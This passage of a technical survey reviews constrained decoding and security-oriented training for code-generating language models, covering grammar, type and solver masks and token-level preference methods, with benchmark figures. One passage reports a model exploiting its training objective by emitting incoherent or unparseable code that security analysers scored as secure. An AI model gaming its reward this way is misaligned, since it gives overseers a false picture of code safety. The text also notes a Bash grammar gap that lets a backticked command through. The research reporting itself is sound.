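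ASAp, short for adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures, estimates $h$ from the invalid tokens it finds while sampling. It aims to match the conditional distribution, a goal its inventors call grammar-aligned decoding. The algorithm keeps a tree of the prefixes it has visited, each with an estimate of $h$ that starts at 1, so it draws the first sample as plain masking would. When it finds an invalid token, it sets that token's estimate to zero and recalculates the estimates of all earlier prefixes as weighted averages. In the two-token example, one visit to a lowers its estimate from 1 to the correct 0.1. Real programs can fail in far more ways, and ASAp has to find each one. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025) write in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that the number of failures to find can grow exponentially with the length of the output. Their method allows some distortion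 to reduce computation.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use a Markov chain instead. They start from a program written under a mask, cut it at a random point and let the masked model write a new ending. The new program $w'$ replaces the old one $w$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(w')\,r(w \mid w')}{p(w)\,r(w' \mid w)}\right\},$$

where $r(w' \mid w)$ is the chance of proposing $w'$ from $w$. The unknown $P(\text{valid})$ cancels out of this ratio. If the chain rewrites the two-token program from scratch each time, it always accepts a move from a to b but accepts only a tenth of the moves back, and in the long run it spends 13% of its time on a. Every intermediate program is valid, so one can stop at any point. After ten steps, the best variant had reduced a standard measure of divergence from the target about fivefold compared with masking.

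A cheaper approach predicts $h$. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, collected 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar and trained a small classifier to predict from the parser's current state and the candidate token whether the output will parse. The decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction. Training took at most five minutes per grammar. The average times per output with a 7-billion-parameter model were:

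| Method | Bit-vector expressions | SQL queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 3.4 s | 5.2 s |
| Masking | 3.0 s | 3.9 s |
| ASAp | 16.6 s | 80.4 s |
| Masking with learned correction | 2.5 s | 4.8 s |

ASAp's SQL time would have been longer if Özgü and colleagues had not simplified one grammar. A single sample on the full version took about 84 minutes. They stopped ASAp after 100 samples per grammar, when it was further from the target than plain masking on 11 of the 14 bit-vector grammars. The learned correction was closer to the target than masking on 12 of the 14, and on three of four SQL queries.

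Matching the conditional distribution does not by itself make programs better. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used their SQLite scripts as starting inputs for a fuzzer, a tool that searches for bugs by running a program on many varied inputs. The fuzzer reached 33.7% of the branches in SQLite's code with scripts from the best Markov chain, compared with 28.3% with masked scripts. But among the three variants of the chain, those closer to the target distribution covered fewer branches, though the differences were small.

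### A ceiling on the gain

Suppose that one of these repairs worked perfectly. A program that does not parse cannot pass its tests, so every correct program is valid, and the definition of conditional probability gives

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{valid})}.$$

A hypothetical model with a pass@1 of 60% would fail 40% of the time. If 3.5% of those failures were syntax errors, as in Mündler and colleagues' TypeScript programs, 1.4% of all its programs would not parse. Conditioning on the grammar would raise pass@1 to 0.60/0.986, or about 60.9%.

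Plain masking may give a slightly different number. With ordinary sampling, it affects only the 1.4% of runs that would have ended in an invalid program, so pass@1 ends up between 60% and 61.4%, and it reaches 61.4% only if every rescued program is correct. The sampling repairs have almost nothing to correct in this case. Rejection sampling also needs only 1.014 attempts per valid program on average, so anyone with a parser can get exact conditioning by resampling until a program parses.

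If a model's pass@1 is $c$ and the constraint rules out a share $s$ of its failures, exact conditioning raises pass@1 to $c/(1 - s(1-c))$. With $c$ at 60%, a constraint that ruled out half of all failures would raise it to 75%. The gain can be large when a model rarely produces valid code, as with the model that wrote `T.Buffer` for `T.Tensor` in every TileLang sample.

The same calculation applies to security. If the joint rate is 40% and 98.6% of programs parse, conditioning on the grammar raises the joint rate to 40.6%. Suppose the model writes version A of the unsubscribe function, which allows SQL injection, three times as often as the safe version B. Both versions parse, so conditioning divides their probabilities by the same number, and A remains three times as likely as B. The grammar that allows only parameterized queries changes this ratio because it excludes version A.

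### Dead ends

These formulas assume that the decoder finishes every program, but a model can start a program that the constraint prevents it from finishing. This happened in the TypeScript example, where the model declared a variable constant and later had to reassign it.

The mask removes forbidden tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which can make an unlikely token likely. Suppose the model puts 99.9% of its probability on a forbidden assignment and 0.06% on a line break. With the assignment removed, the line break's share rises to 60%. Line breaks and comments don't change what the program does, so they remain legal, and the model still puts most of its probability on the assignment at the next step. The output can fill up with blank lines until it reaches the length limit. A useful completion may exist, but it begins with tokens to which the model gives very low probability.

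A sensible-looking choice can also lead to a wrong answer instead of padding. In an illustration from *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026), the correct output is "major success", but the model's most probable first words, "great" and "huge", are not in the grammar. Greedy decoding picks "real" instead and ends with "real disaster". *GrammarRL* trains the model in advance on its own masked outputs, rewarding those to which the original model assigns high probability and from which it can reconstruct the input. On three language tasks, none of them programming, this improved greedy masked decoding by 9.8 points on average. On two of the three, it matched or beat sampling methods that generated ten times as much text.

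Another remedy is to backtrack when a token fails a check. One of the search methods in Princis and colleagues' system returns to the start of the last line and lowers the scores along the rejected path, so that it can select a different continuation.

The length limit also creates dead ends, because a prefix may need more tokens to complete than remain. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, studied this in a small model that translates English sentences into graphs of their meaning. With a limit of 68 tokens, ordinary masking left 74 of 1,132 graphs unfinished. Zhang's decoder always keeps one complete legal ending stored. It accepts the model's preferred token only if it can find a new ending that fits within the limit, and otherwise follows the stored one. All 1,132 graphs were then valid, and their average similarity to the correct graphs rose by 5.1 points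 out of 100. However, the stored ending only has to be legal, so in a program it might close the open brackets and return nothing.

### Why a preference gives no guarantee

A token preference avoids most dead ends because it forbids nothing, but the model can still generate the bad token, since softmax gives every token with a finite score a positive probability. Subtracting 5 from a token's score divides its odds by about 148, but only subtracting infinity, as a mask does, makes them zero. Training methods that favour secure code, such as SVEN, also change scores by finite amounts. Top-k or top-p sampling may discard the bad token, depending on the prompt.

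Even an unlikely failure can become likely over many samples. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a vulnerable program on each attempt, the chance of at least one vulnerable program in 1,000 independent attempts is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

An average rate can also hide prompts on which the model nearly always fails, and an attacker can look for them. In Zhang's experiments, ordinary training on 600 sentences reduced the probability on forbidden tokens from 14% to below 2% within the first sixth of training. But for 10.2% of the test sentences, all eight samples from a model trained on 600 sentences were invalid, 13 times the share expected if failures were independent. With the full training set of about 9,000 sentences, that share fell to 0.4%.

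### Bounding the remaining probability

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on how much probability a model leaves, for a given prompt, on outputs that violate a given property. It searches a tree of possible outputs, repeatedly taking the most probable unresolved branch and either extending it by one token or, if the output is complete, checking it against the property. The probability of satisfying the property is at least the total probability of the outputs that have passed, and at most 1 minus the total of those that have failed.

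In the two-token example, the bounds on the probability of a valid output start at 0 and 1. The algorithm explores a first because it is more probable, and finds valid outputs with total probability 0.06 and invalid outputs with total probability 0.54. The true value must then lie between 0.06 and 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. Exploring b brings both bounds to 0.46. For longer outputs the bounds rarely meet, but they are correct whenever the algorithm stops, whereas an estimate from random samples can miss rare failures.

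Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on 300 prompts, each pairing an adversarial instruction with C or C++ code to complete. They bounded each prompt's chance of producing an insecure completion, and called the prompt risky if that chance was certain to exceed 10% and safe if it was certain not to. A safe prompt can therefore still produce insecure code up to 10% of the time. Depending on the model, 97 to 155 prompts were risky, 19 to 59 were safe, and the bounds were too wide to classify the rest. In two reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, the final answer was still risky in 22% and 49% of the cases where the code drafted in the reasoning had passed the check.

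The bounds hold for completions of at most 32 tokens, sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities, and the computation needed grows quickly with length. They also depend on the definition of insecure code, which here was a set of text patterns and syntax queries from an existing benchmark. BEAVER therefore bounds the probability that a completion matches one of these patterns. Harmless code can match, and code with a vulnerability that no pattern describes counts as secure. For example, patterns for SQL queries built by joining strings would not match version E of the unsubscribe function, which lets anyone delete anyone else's address.

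## Experiments with grammar, type and solver constraints

A constraint that excludes only syntax errors adds about one percentage point to pass@1, by the ceiling calculation. Several groups have measured such gains directly, for constraints ranging from a plain grammar to a solver that reasons about a program's values. The stronger constraints exclude more failures, but their designers had to restrict the language, supply part of the answer in advance or accept long waits.

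### Grammars in TypeScript

Mündler and colleagues measured the effects of grammar and type constraints on the same programs. They tested six open models on TypeScript versions of two sets of short exercises, HumanEval (159 tasks, four attempts each) and MBPP (384 tasks, one attempt each). The models had to write a function from a description, translate one from Python, or repair one that did not compile. A program counted as correct if it passed the exercise's unit tests.

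They calculated the best case for grammar constraints without running a constrained decoder. They assumed that a perfect grammar mask, of the kind Ugare and colleagues' SynCode approximates, would turn every program with a syntax error into one that compiles. When the models wrote functions from descriptions, this ideal mask would have removed only 9.0% of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 4.8% on MBPP. Qwen2.5 32B, the model with the highest pass rates, made no syntax errors in its 636 HumanEval programs.

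A real grammar mask can do worse than no mask. Nagy and colleagues ran their decoder, ChopChop, on 72 MBPP tasks in TypeScript, with three models at five sampling temperatures (a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens). That makes 360 programs per model and method. They checked only whether each program compiled, not whether it did its task. These are the numbers that compiled:

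| Model | No constraint | Grammar | Types, small fragment | Types, larger fragment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 214 | 126 | 274 | 337 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 308 | 289 | 339 | 351 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 259 | 236 | 319 | 347 |

The grammar lowered the count for every model, probably because it covered only a small fragment of TypeScript and excluded many programs that would have compiled. The 72 tasks are the ones out of 809 that can be solved within this fragment. The prompt told the models to stay inside it, but they often did not follow the instruction. For example, the fragment lacks `new Array(...)`, so a model would write `newArray(...)` instead, which the grammar accepts as a function call although no such function exists.

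A grammar can also be too permissive. In another experiment by the same group, the models had to rewrite programs in a small functional language, where `f x y` means "call f with x and y". Under the grammar mask, CodeLlama-7B produced "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program using explicit variable". Every word is a legal name, so the text parses as a series of function calls.

### Why a grammar helped more in Bash

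NVIDIA's *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding* reports a much larger effect. The company's AI Red Team gave 299 command-line tasks to 13 models with roughly 0.4 to 4 billion parameters. Grammar-constrained decoding raised the average pass rate from 62.5% to 75.2%. Qwen3-0.6B solved 177 tasks, up from 50, while the stronger Qwen2.5-3B improved only from 223 to 226.

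Under exact conditioning, a constraint would have to exclude about 45% of all failures to produce the average gain. In the TypeScript experiments, syntax errors made up 3.5% of failures. Much of the difference probably comes from what the grammars cover. A TypeScript grammar describes the whole language, but each of these grammars describes a single command, with subcommands and options that a program extracts from the command's help text or a tool description.

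One task was to encode a file in Base64 with the `openssl` program. After `openssl`, the smallest model gave its highest score to the token `2`, which begins no valid subcommand. The grammar allowed only valid subcommands, and the model then wrote `openssl base64` and solved the task. Choosing the right subcommand and options is a large part of writing a one-line command, whereas writing a TypeScript function mostly requires getting logic right that no grammar describes.

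The grammar may also have revealed part of the answer. In a task about deleting the files named in a list, it included `cat`, `xargs` and a pipe, all of which appear in the reference solution, `cat /workspace/files.txt | xargs rm`. If NVIDIA chose the commands this way for every task, some of the gain comes from the hint.

The constrained runs also included a retry. A parser checked each command before execution, and if it found a syntax error, the model received the error message and generated a new command without the grammar. The comparison runs had no retry, so the 12.7-point gain is the combined effect of the grammar and the retry.

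The benefit disappeared on the 38 tasks that needed loops, background jobs or chains of commands, where the average pass rate went from 69.4% to 69.0%. Over all 3,887 model-task pairs, the constrained mode fixed 676 failures and broke 181 solutions that had worked. Some of these losses came from incomplete grammars. Others came from tasks with several good solutions, where the grammar steered the model away from the one it would otherwise have generated.

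These constraints do not make the commands safe, and NVIDIA does not claim they do. The team's grammar for the search program `grep` bans pipes, semicolons and parentheses in search terms but allows backticks. It therefore accepts the word `reboot` between backticks, which Bash would run as a command. A stricter grammar could close this gap, and the team suggests rules such as requiring timeouts and encrypted connections.

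### Types

A type mask has to track what each name means. Mündler and colleagues do this with a prefix automaton, which reads the program character by character and can have several states active at once, one for each way to interpret the text so far. Each state records the piece of syntax in progress, the names in scope with their types, and the type that the surrounding code requires. Because the construction ensures that every reachable state leads to at least one complete, well-typed program, a prefix is acceptable as long as any state is active.

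In the earlier example `parseInt(num`, one state records that `num` is a number where a string is required, so the type search allows only members that lead to a string, such as `.toString`. If the next token is `ber`, no valid state remains, because no declared name starts with `number`, and the decoder rejects the token.

The official TypeScript compiler has more than 427,000 lines of code, while the researchers' checker has about 11,000 and covers only part of the language. To estimate what a complete checker would achieve, the researchers kept every program that compiled without constraints and regenerated only the others, using the type mask. Because the mask is never applied to programs that already compiled, it cannot lower the pass rate.

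When the models wrote functions from descriptions, the type mask removed 74.8% of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. But pass@1 rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, or about 1.9 percentage points. In translation it rose by 5.0% in relative terms. The HumanEval results for four of the models show why:

| Model | Failed to compile, of 636 | With type mask | pass@1 | With type mask |
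| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 2 | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

The strong models' programs rarely fail to compile. For Qwen2.5 32B, 2.7% failed, so no type mask could have raised its pass@1 by more than 2.7 points. The weak models' programs fail to compile more often, but most of those that compile only because of the mask are still wrong. Over both benchmarks, the mask made 21 more of Qwen2.5 32B's programs compile, and 15 of them passed the tests. It made 99 more of Gemma 2 2B's programs compile, and only about 15 of those passed.

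Type constraints helped fix one program by DeepSeek Coder 33B that searches for the largest divisor of a number. The loop was correct, but the program returned nothing if the loop found no divisor, which the type rules forbid. The mask forced the model to add another statement, and it added `return 1;`. The type rules would also have accepted `return 7;`, so the correct value came from the model.

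Repair improved the most, by 37% in relative terms, because every program in that test started out broken. Gemma 2 2B repaired 20.9% of its HumanEval cases with the mask and 11.6% without it. Most of the remaining compilation errors across the experiments came from dead ends, in which the model never finished the program.

The mask added 39% to the median running time on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The overhead stayed this low because the model's first choice of token was acceptable 99.4% of the time in the run the researchers analysed. When they instead checked the entire vocabulary at every step, every task exceeded the five-minute limit.

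Nagy and colleagues found that type constraints increased the number of programs that compiled for all three models. The tool by Mündler and colleagues, which supports the larger language fragment in that comparison, had its widest lead at the highest temperature, where the models tended to use features outside the smaller fragment.

### Training on typing decisions

A type mask filters a model's output but does not teach the model the type rules. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a Java example in which CodeT5 must write code that returns the first odd number in a list. Without a mask, its code returns a variable that does not exist. With the mask, it generates a well-typed program that is still wrong. The correct program relies on an automatic conversion between two Java types, and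 CodeT5 assigns that program a low probability, possibly because it has not learned that the conversion is legal.

TyFlow trains the model to produce a series of typing decisions instead of program text. It starts from a goal, such as "a program of some type". If the model chooses the rule for function calls, the system replaces the goal with two smaller ones, a function and an argument of the type the function takes. The model then works on the first of these, and is given the available variables and the type the goal requires. When no goals remain, the decisions determine a complete program that satisfies the type rules.

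Huang and colleagues tested TyFlow on a model with only 220 million parameters. In SuFu, a small functional language for which they had just 290 programs, the share of programs that failed to compile fell from 83.1% to zero, and pass@1 rose from 24.1% to 37.9%. In Java, compilation failures fell from 38.5% to 3.5%, but pass@1 rose only from 10.4% to 11.9%, or one extra task in the test set. TyFlow was also trained on an additional dataset to learn the new format, so the comparison with ordinary CodeT5 does not isolate the method's effect.

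A separate test on SuFu avoids that problem by adding the checks one at a time. Without any checks, 74.3% of the programs failed to compile. Grammar checks reduced this to 72.1%, and adding type checks reduced it to zero. Pass@1 rose from 24.1% to 27.6% with grammar checks, then to 37.9% when type checks were added. Type checks helped much more here than in TypeScript, which is to be expected when a weak model writes in a language where most of its programs break the type rules.

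### Equivalence to a given program

The equivalence constraint of Nagy and colleagues checks more than types, since it compares the new program with an original that is already correct. They gave three models ten small programs to restructure, again at five temperatures, which made 150 runs per method. A run succeeded if it ended with a complete program equivalent to the original. With a plain prompt, 118 runs succeeded under the equivalence constraint, and none succeeded without constraints or with only a grammar.

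The zeros exaggerate the difference, because the models often put explanations around their code, which counted as failure. A second prompt included an instruction to mark off the code, and the evaluation excluded any other text. With this prompt, 26 runs succeeded without constraints, 39 with the grammar and 124 with the equivalence constraint.

One of the original programs was `start + (end - start) * scale`. Under the grammar mask, CodeLlama-7B multiplied both `end` and `start` by `scale`, subtracted one product from the other and stopped. The result parses and runs, but it lacks the final `+ start`. The equivalence constraint would have made the model add the missing term before stopping.

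### A language in which scripts cannot crash

A narrow language can give guarantees about how a program runs even without a reference program. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) describes such a language, built at Netflix for an experimental video game. Players describe a new ability in words, and a model writes a script for it while the game runs. No programmer sees the script first, so it must not crash the game or run forever.

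The scripts use sLua, a restricted and strongly typed version of the language Lua. The decoder uses a "tree of parsers", a set of small grammars for different parts of the language, into which it inserts the names and types available at each point. Li and colleagues prove that every script the decoder finishes will terminate and run without errors. The proof rests on these restrictions:

- Scripts cannot contain null values. A script cannot ask for the character at a location and forget that the location may be empty. It has to pass a function to the game, which calls that function only if a character is there.
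- Scripts have no arrays or other data structures that can grow, so they cannot read past the end of one.
- A `while` loop stops after 100 rounds.
- A function can call only functions defined before it, which rules out recursion.
- The game offers the scripts 55 functions, none of which can fail if its arguments have the right types.
- When one ability triggers another, the game stops the chain after three steps.

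Rice's theorem is no obstacle here, because every sLua script halts by design. The token mask provides only part of this guarantee. The translation of sLua into ordinary Lua limits loops, and the game engine limits chains.

The guarantee also does not cover what the script does. A healing spell that calls `UpdateHealth(-5)` satisfies every rule but harms the patient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the quality of sets of generated abilities from 1 to 100, partly by how well each script matched its own description. Each method generated 80 sets. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder with the constraint had the highest success rate, and all of its failures were scripts that did not end within 1,500 tokens. But 33 of its sets scored above 90, compared with 38 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the constraint and with a chance to correct its errors, though Claude was scoring its own work. Some of the unconstrained failures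 broke rules specific to sLua, such as its ban on comments, which would not matter in ordinary Lua.

### Solvers inside the decoder

C is a much harder case, since a programmer cannot simply remove pointers from it. AGDecode, the system of Maghera and colleagues, keeps a large subset of C and looks for three faults: following a null pointer, dividing by zero and reading a variable that has no value yet. Whether these occur depends on the values that variables can have and on the tests the program has already made. The system turns each unfinished program into a logical question as follows:

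1. It parses the prefix into a tree and puts a placeholder wherever the model has yet to write something.
2. It collects the conditions attached to each grammar rule. For a division, the result must equal the first value divided by the second, and the second must not be zero.
3. It translates these conditions into logical implications. For each placeholder, it adds a variable that stands for the choice of grammar rule to fill it.
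4. It asks the solver Z3 whether some set of choices gives a program in which no run reaches an error.

An unguarded `16 / num` fails this test because a run with `num` equal to zero reaches the error. If the program has already executed `if (num == 0) return;`, only runs with a nonzero `num` reach the division, so it is safe.

In one generated program, the model wrote `assert(arr);` and later read from the array `arr`. The system accepted the read because the assertion stops the program if `arr` is null. When the researchers deleted the assertion, the system rejected the read. Accepting the read therefore assumes that the assertion stays in the finished program, but a common C compiler setting removes all assertions.

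Maghera and colleagues tested AGDecode with CodeLlama-13B on 77 HumanEval tasks, which they adapted from C++ and chose for their use of memory and pointers. They gave the solver five seconds per query, and 22% to 25% of queries timed out, depending on the temperature. The solver usually took one or two milliseconds to reject a token, but one to two seconds to confirm that a prefix was still safe.

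Half-written expressions caused most of the timeouts. After `arr[i`, the index could still become `i`, `i + 1`, `i * i` or an element of an array whose name begins with i, and the solver has to consider all of these. Once the statement is complete, the check is often easy again. Checking at the end of each statement may therefore be practical even when checking at every token is not.

The effect of a timeout on the guarantee depends on the decoder's mode. In conservative mode, the decoder rejects any token that the solver cannot settle, so the finished program is free of the three faults, but the decoder may reject good code. The experiments used speculative mode, which accepts these tokens and relies on a later query to check the longer prefix. If the solver approves that prefix, it approves every token in it. If it finds an error, any token added since the last approved prefix may have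 caused it, and the prototype cannot go back to replace that token. If the query about the finished program times out, the program has no guarantee.

Even a complete answer from the solver covers only the three faults. The system has no full model of memory, so it cannot ensure memory safety in general, and a program that reads beyond the end of an array can pass. The experiments also do not show whether the constraint improves programs. Maghera and colleagues report solver times and individual examples, but not how many of the 77 programs were complete or correct, and they did not compare the programs with unconstrained output.

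### Effects on reasoning

Besides excluding some programs, constraints might also change how well a model reasons about a problem. Huang and colleagues expect constraints to help, reasoning that a model that does not have to keep track of syntax and types can devote more of its capacity to the algorithm. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found that constraints hurt the performance of small models. Models with about 3 billion parameters still lost accuracy when they had to answer directly in a fixed data format, and Ray describes the errors as semantic, not structural.

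A likely reason is that many formats leave no room for intermediate steps. If the only field is `answer`, the model must start with the answer. Ray proposes to "reason free, constrain late", meaning that the model first works through the problem in ordinary text and then puts the result into the required format. A full programming language leaves more room for reasoning, since a model can use comments and helper variables, but sLua, for example, allows no comments. Ray also recommends measuring valid formatting and correct answers separately, and counting the outputs that are valid but wrong.

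The TypeScript study by Mündler and colleagues kept every program that already compiled, so it could not show whether the mask makes good programs worse. The Bash experiment could, and its 181 broken solutions suggest that masking can do this, although incomplete grammars explain some of them.

The constrained models in these experiments were all open models with at most 34 billion parameters, far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026. The gains from types will probably shrink as models improve, at least in popular languages. On HumanEval, 103 programs from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model failed to compile, compared with 45 from the 9-billion model and 15 from the 27-billion model. There is more to gain in rarer languages and those with stricter compilers. Mündler and colleagues cite a benchmark of difficult Rust tasks on which 18% of the programs from OpenAI's o1-mini and 27%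 of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to compile. In OCaml and Haskell, the failure rate was 40% to 60% for every model tested. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones very likely fail less often.

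## Experiments with token preferences and required phrases for security

A program can pass every type check and still allow SQL injection. The flaw is often in just a few tokens, such as the plus signs that join the visitor's address to the query in version A of the unsubscribe function. Researchers have tried to make such tokens less likely through training, or to forbid them during decoding and require safer ones. Both approaches increase the share of programs that security scanners accept. The joint rate, which is the share of programs that both pass the scanners and work, has usually risen much less, and on some tasks it has fallen.

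### Prefix tuning

He and Vechev introduced the best-known training method, SVEN, in *Large Language Models for Code* (2023). SVEN trains a short sequence of vectors that the model processes before the prompt, a technique called prefix tuning, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. (This prefix is unrelated to the program prefix that a decoder checks.) The vectors don't correspond to words, but they influence every token that follows. One set steers the model towards secure code and another towards vulnerable code. The training data consist of vulnerable programs and their fixes, and cover nine classes of weakness.

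In He and Vechev's tests, SVEN raised the share of secure programs generated by the model CodeGen-2.7B from 59% to 92%. They computed this security rate by removing duplicates and programs that did not compile, then measuring the share of the rest that the static analyser CodeQL accepted. Fu and colleagues object that removing duplicates distorts the result. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, its security rate is 50%, although a user would get secure code one time in ten. The rate also does not measure whether the programs work.

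Their benchmark, CodeGuard+, measures both properties on the same programs. It has 91 tasks in Python, C and C++, and covers 34 classes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. Fu and colleagues spent most of their effort making older security tasks testable. The original unsubscribe prompt, for example, did not define unsubscribing, so they specified that the program should delete the address.

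| | Security rate | pass@1 | Joint rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 53.7% | 49.9% | 26.1% |
| CodeGen-2.7B with SVEN | 71.9% | 43.0% | 29.1% |

SVEN raised the security rate by 18 percentage points but the joint rate by only 3, because fewer of its programs worked. On the unsubscribe task, the joint rate fell by 74 points because the model often wrote incomplete queries such as the one in version C. On a task to greet a visitor by name on a web page, all of SVEN's programs counted as secure, compared with 23% without SVEN, but the joint rate fell from 18% to 4%.

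SVEN also did worse on weaknesses outside its training data. With a different sampling method, its joint rate was 51% on tasks from the nine weakness classes it was trained on and 28% on the others, though the other tasks may be harder.

### Training on the tokens that differ

Preference training uses a secure and an insecure answer to the same task and adjusts the model's weights to make the secure one more likely. The two answers are usually almost identical. Versions A and B of the unsubscribe function share every token up to the value of `email`, so a method that spreads the training signal over the whole program applies most of it to tokens that don't affect security.

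*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) presents a method that compares only the tokens that differ, called localized preference optimization. Write $y^+$ for the secure program and $y^-$ for the insecure one, and let $D^+$ and $D^-$ be the positions of the tokens that occur in only one of them. Training tries to increase

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_{i \in D^+} \log \pi(y_i^+) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_{i \in D^-} \log \pi(y_i^-),$$

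where $\pi(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives token $i$ after everything before it, $|y|$ is the program's length and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta - \gamma)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the pressure eases once $\Delta$ exceeds the margin $\gamma$. A second term trains the model to keep predicting the remaining tokens of the secure program, so that it does not forget how to write ordinary code.

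GPT-4o wrote the training data, about 10,000 pairs of Python programs with explanations of the flaw and the fix. Static analysers found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. After GPT-4o had revised them once in response to the warnings, 12.7% still had problems. The results for the model StarCoder2-7B were:

| Training | Insecure programs | pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
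| Secure examples only | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Preferences over all tokens | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Preferences over differing tokens | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| The same, without the second term | 8.0% | 27.4% |

Restricting the comparison to the differing tokens had a large effect. It also helped with unfamiliar flaws. When the training data excluded every weakness class in the test, 16.6% of the programs were insecure, still far below 56.3%. On a harder set of security tasks, however, 59.8% of the programs were still insecure even after the full training.

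The last row has the best security score but the worst code. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* attributes this to the model exploiting its training objective. The model learned to write incoherent text or code that does not parse, which an analyser can mistake for secure code. Even from the better result of 11.4%, we cannot tell how many programs were both secure and functional, because the two columns come from different sets of tasks.

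Research on individual tokens has continued in 2026. *DeepGuard* (2026) gives an example of command injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a system command. In this example, DeepGuard's training lowers the probability of the letter `f` that begins an f-string, Python's notation for inserting variables into text, and changes most other probabilities very little. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If the penalty is too weak, pass@1 can fall, and if it is too strong, security improves less.

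*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) points out that a single token rarely causes a vulnerability. More often, the program is missing logic, doesn't check a condition thoroughly enough or misuses a resource. Its method therefore rewards the individual tokens of known secure patterns, but penalizes the whole program if it contains a vulnerability. All these methods only shift probabilities, so the model can still write insecure code.

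### Required and forbidden phrases

Fu and colleagues also tested an approach that needs no training. For each task, they wrote down phrases that the program had to contain and phrases that it must not contain. They consider an undergraduate course in security sufficient preparation for this. Some of their phrases are:

| Task | Required | Forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format numbers as text in C | `snprintf` | `sprintf` |
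| Return the array element at a user's index | `if (i >= 0 && i < size)` | |
| Read data in the YAML format | `yaml.safe_load` | `yaml.load` |
| Use newly allocated memory | `if (buf == NULL)` | |
| Avoid using memory after freeing it | | `buffer` |

`snprintf` takes a maximum length, whereas `sprintf` can write past the end of the available memory. The condition in the second row is a template that Fu and colleagues fill with the names from the prompt.

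A simple mask can block a forbidden phrase, but a required phrase has to enter the program at some point without ruining it. Constrained beam sampling handles this by developing 25 partial programs side by side. At each step, it

1. extends the partial programs with sampled tokens, avoiding any that might lead to a forbidden phrase;
2. adds candidates in which it forces the next token of a required phrase;
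3. groups all candidates by how much of the required phrases they contain, and keeps the most probable ones from each group.

The grouping keeps the forced candidates from being dropped, since they would often rank below more natural ones in a direct comparison. The model's probabilities influence where the phrase goes, but no rule specifies where it belongs. The search does not always succeed, so for each task Fu and colleagues generated programs until ten met the constraints, up to a limit of 100. Tasks with no program that met the constraints scored zero.

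For CodeLlama-34B, the joint rate rose from 49.0% to 60.9%, while pass@1 fell from 81.7% to 69.8%. Subtracting one from the other shows what happened to the rest:

| Outcome | Beam sampling | With phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works, judged secure | 49% | 61% |
| Works, judged vulnerable | 33% | 9% |
| Fails | 18% | 30% |

The share of working but vulnerable programs fell by 24 points. In net terms, half of this became an increase in secure working programs and half an increase in failures. Of the programs that worked, about 87% were secure according to the analysers, up from 60%. (Fu and colleagues give a figure of 63% for the constrained programs, because they average over tasks and count a task without any working program as 0%.)

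Required phrases also raised CodeGen-2.7B's joint rate more than SVEN's prefix tuning did. With beam sampling, the rate was 33.8% for the plain model, 36.3% with SVEN and 51.3% with phrases. Combining SVEN with phrases gave 46.3%, probably because SVEN's programs work less often.

When given required phrases, six open models, the smallest with 2.7 billion parameters, beat GPT-4's joint rate of 47.5%. This result is weaker than it seems because GPT-4 received no phrases and used ordinary top-p sampling, while CodeLlama-34B reached 49.0% with beam sampling alone. The phrases also reveal part of the solution, as the command grammars in NVIDIA's Bash experiment did. For example, a model required to write `yaml.safe_load` no longer has to select the safe function itself.

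### The right phrase in the wrong place

About 13% of CodeLlama-34B's working programs were vulnerable according to the analysers, although they met every phrase constraint. A phrase is a property of the text, whereas a vulnerability usually depends on what the surrounding code does. One CodeGuard+ task is to allocate memory, copy 100 characters into it and print them. Its required phrase is `if (buf == NULL)`, because the allocation can fail and return a null pointer. The following program contains the phrase:

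```c
char* buf = malloc(1024);
fgets(buf, 101, stdin);
if (buf == NULL) return 1;
printf("%s", buf);
```

The check comes too late because the second line has already written to the memory. A comment containing the same words would also satisfy the constraint. A solver-based decoder such as AGDecode can distinguish these cases.

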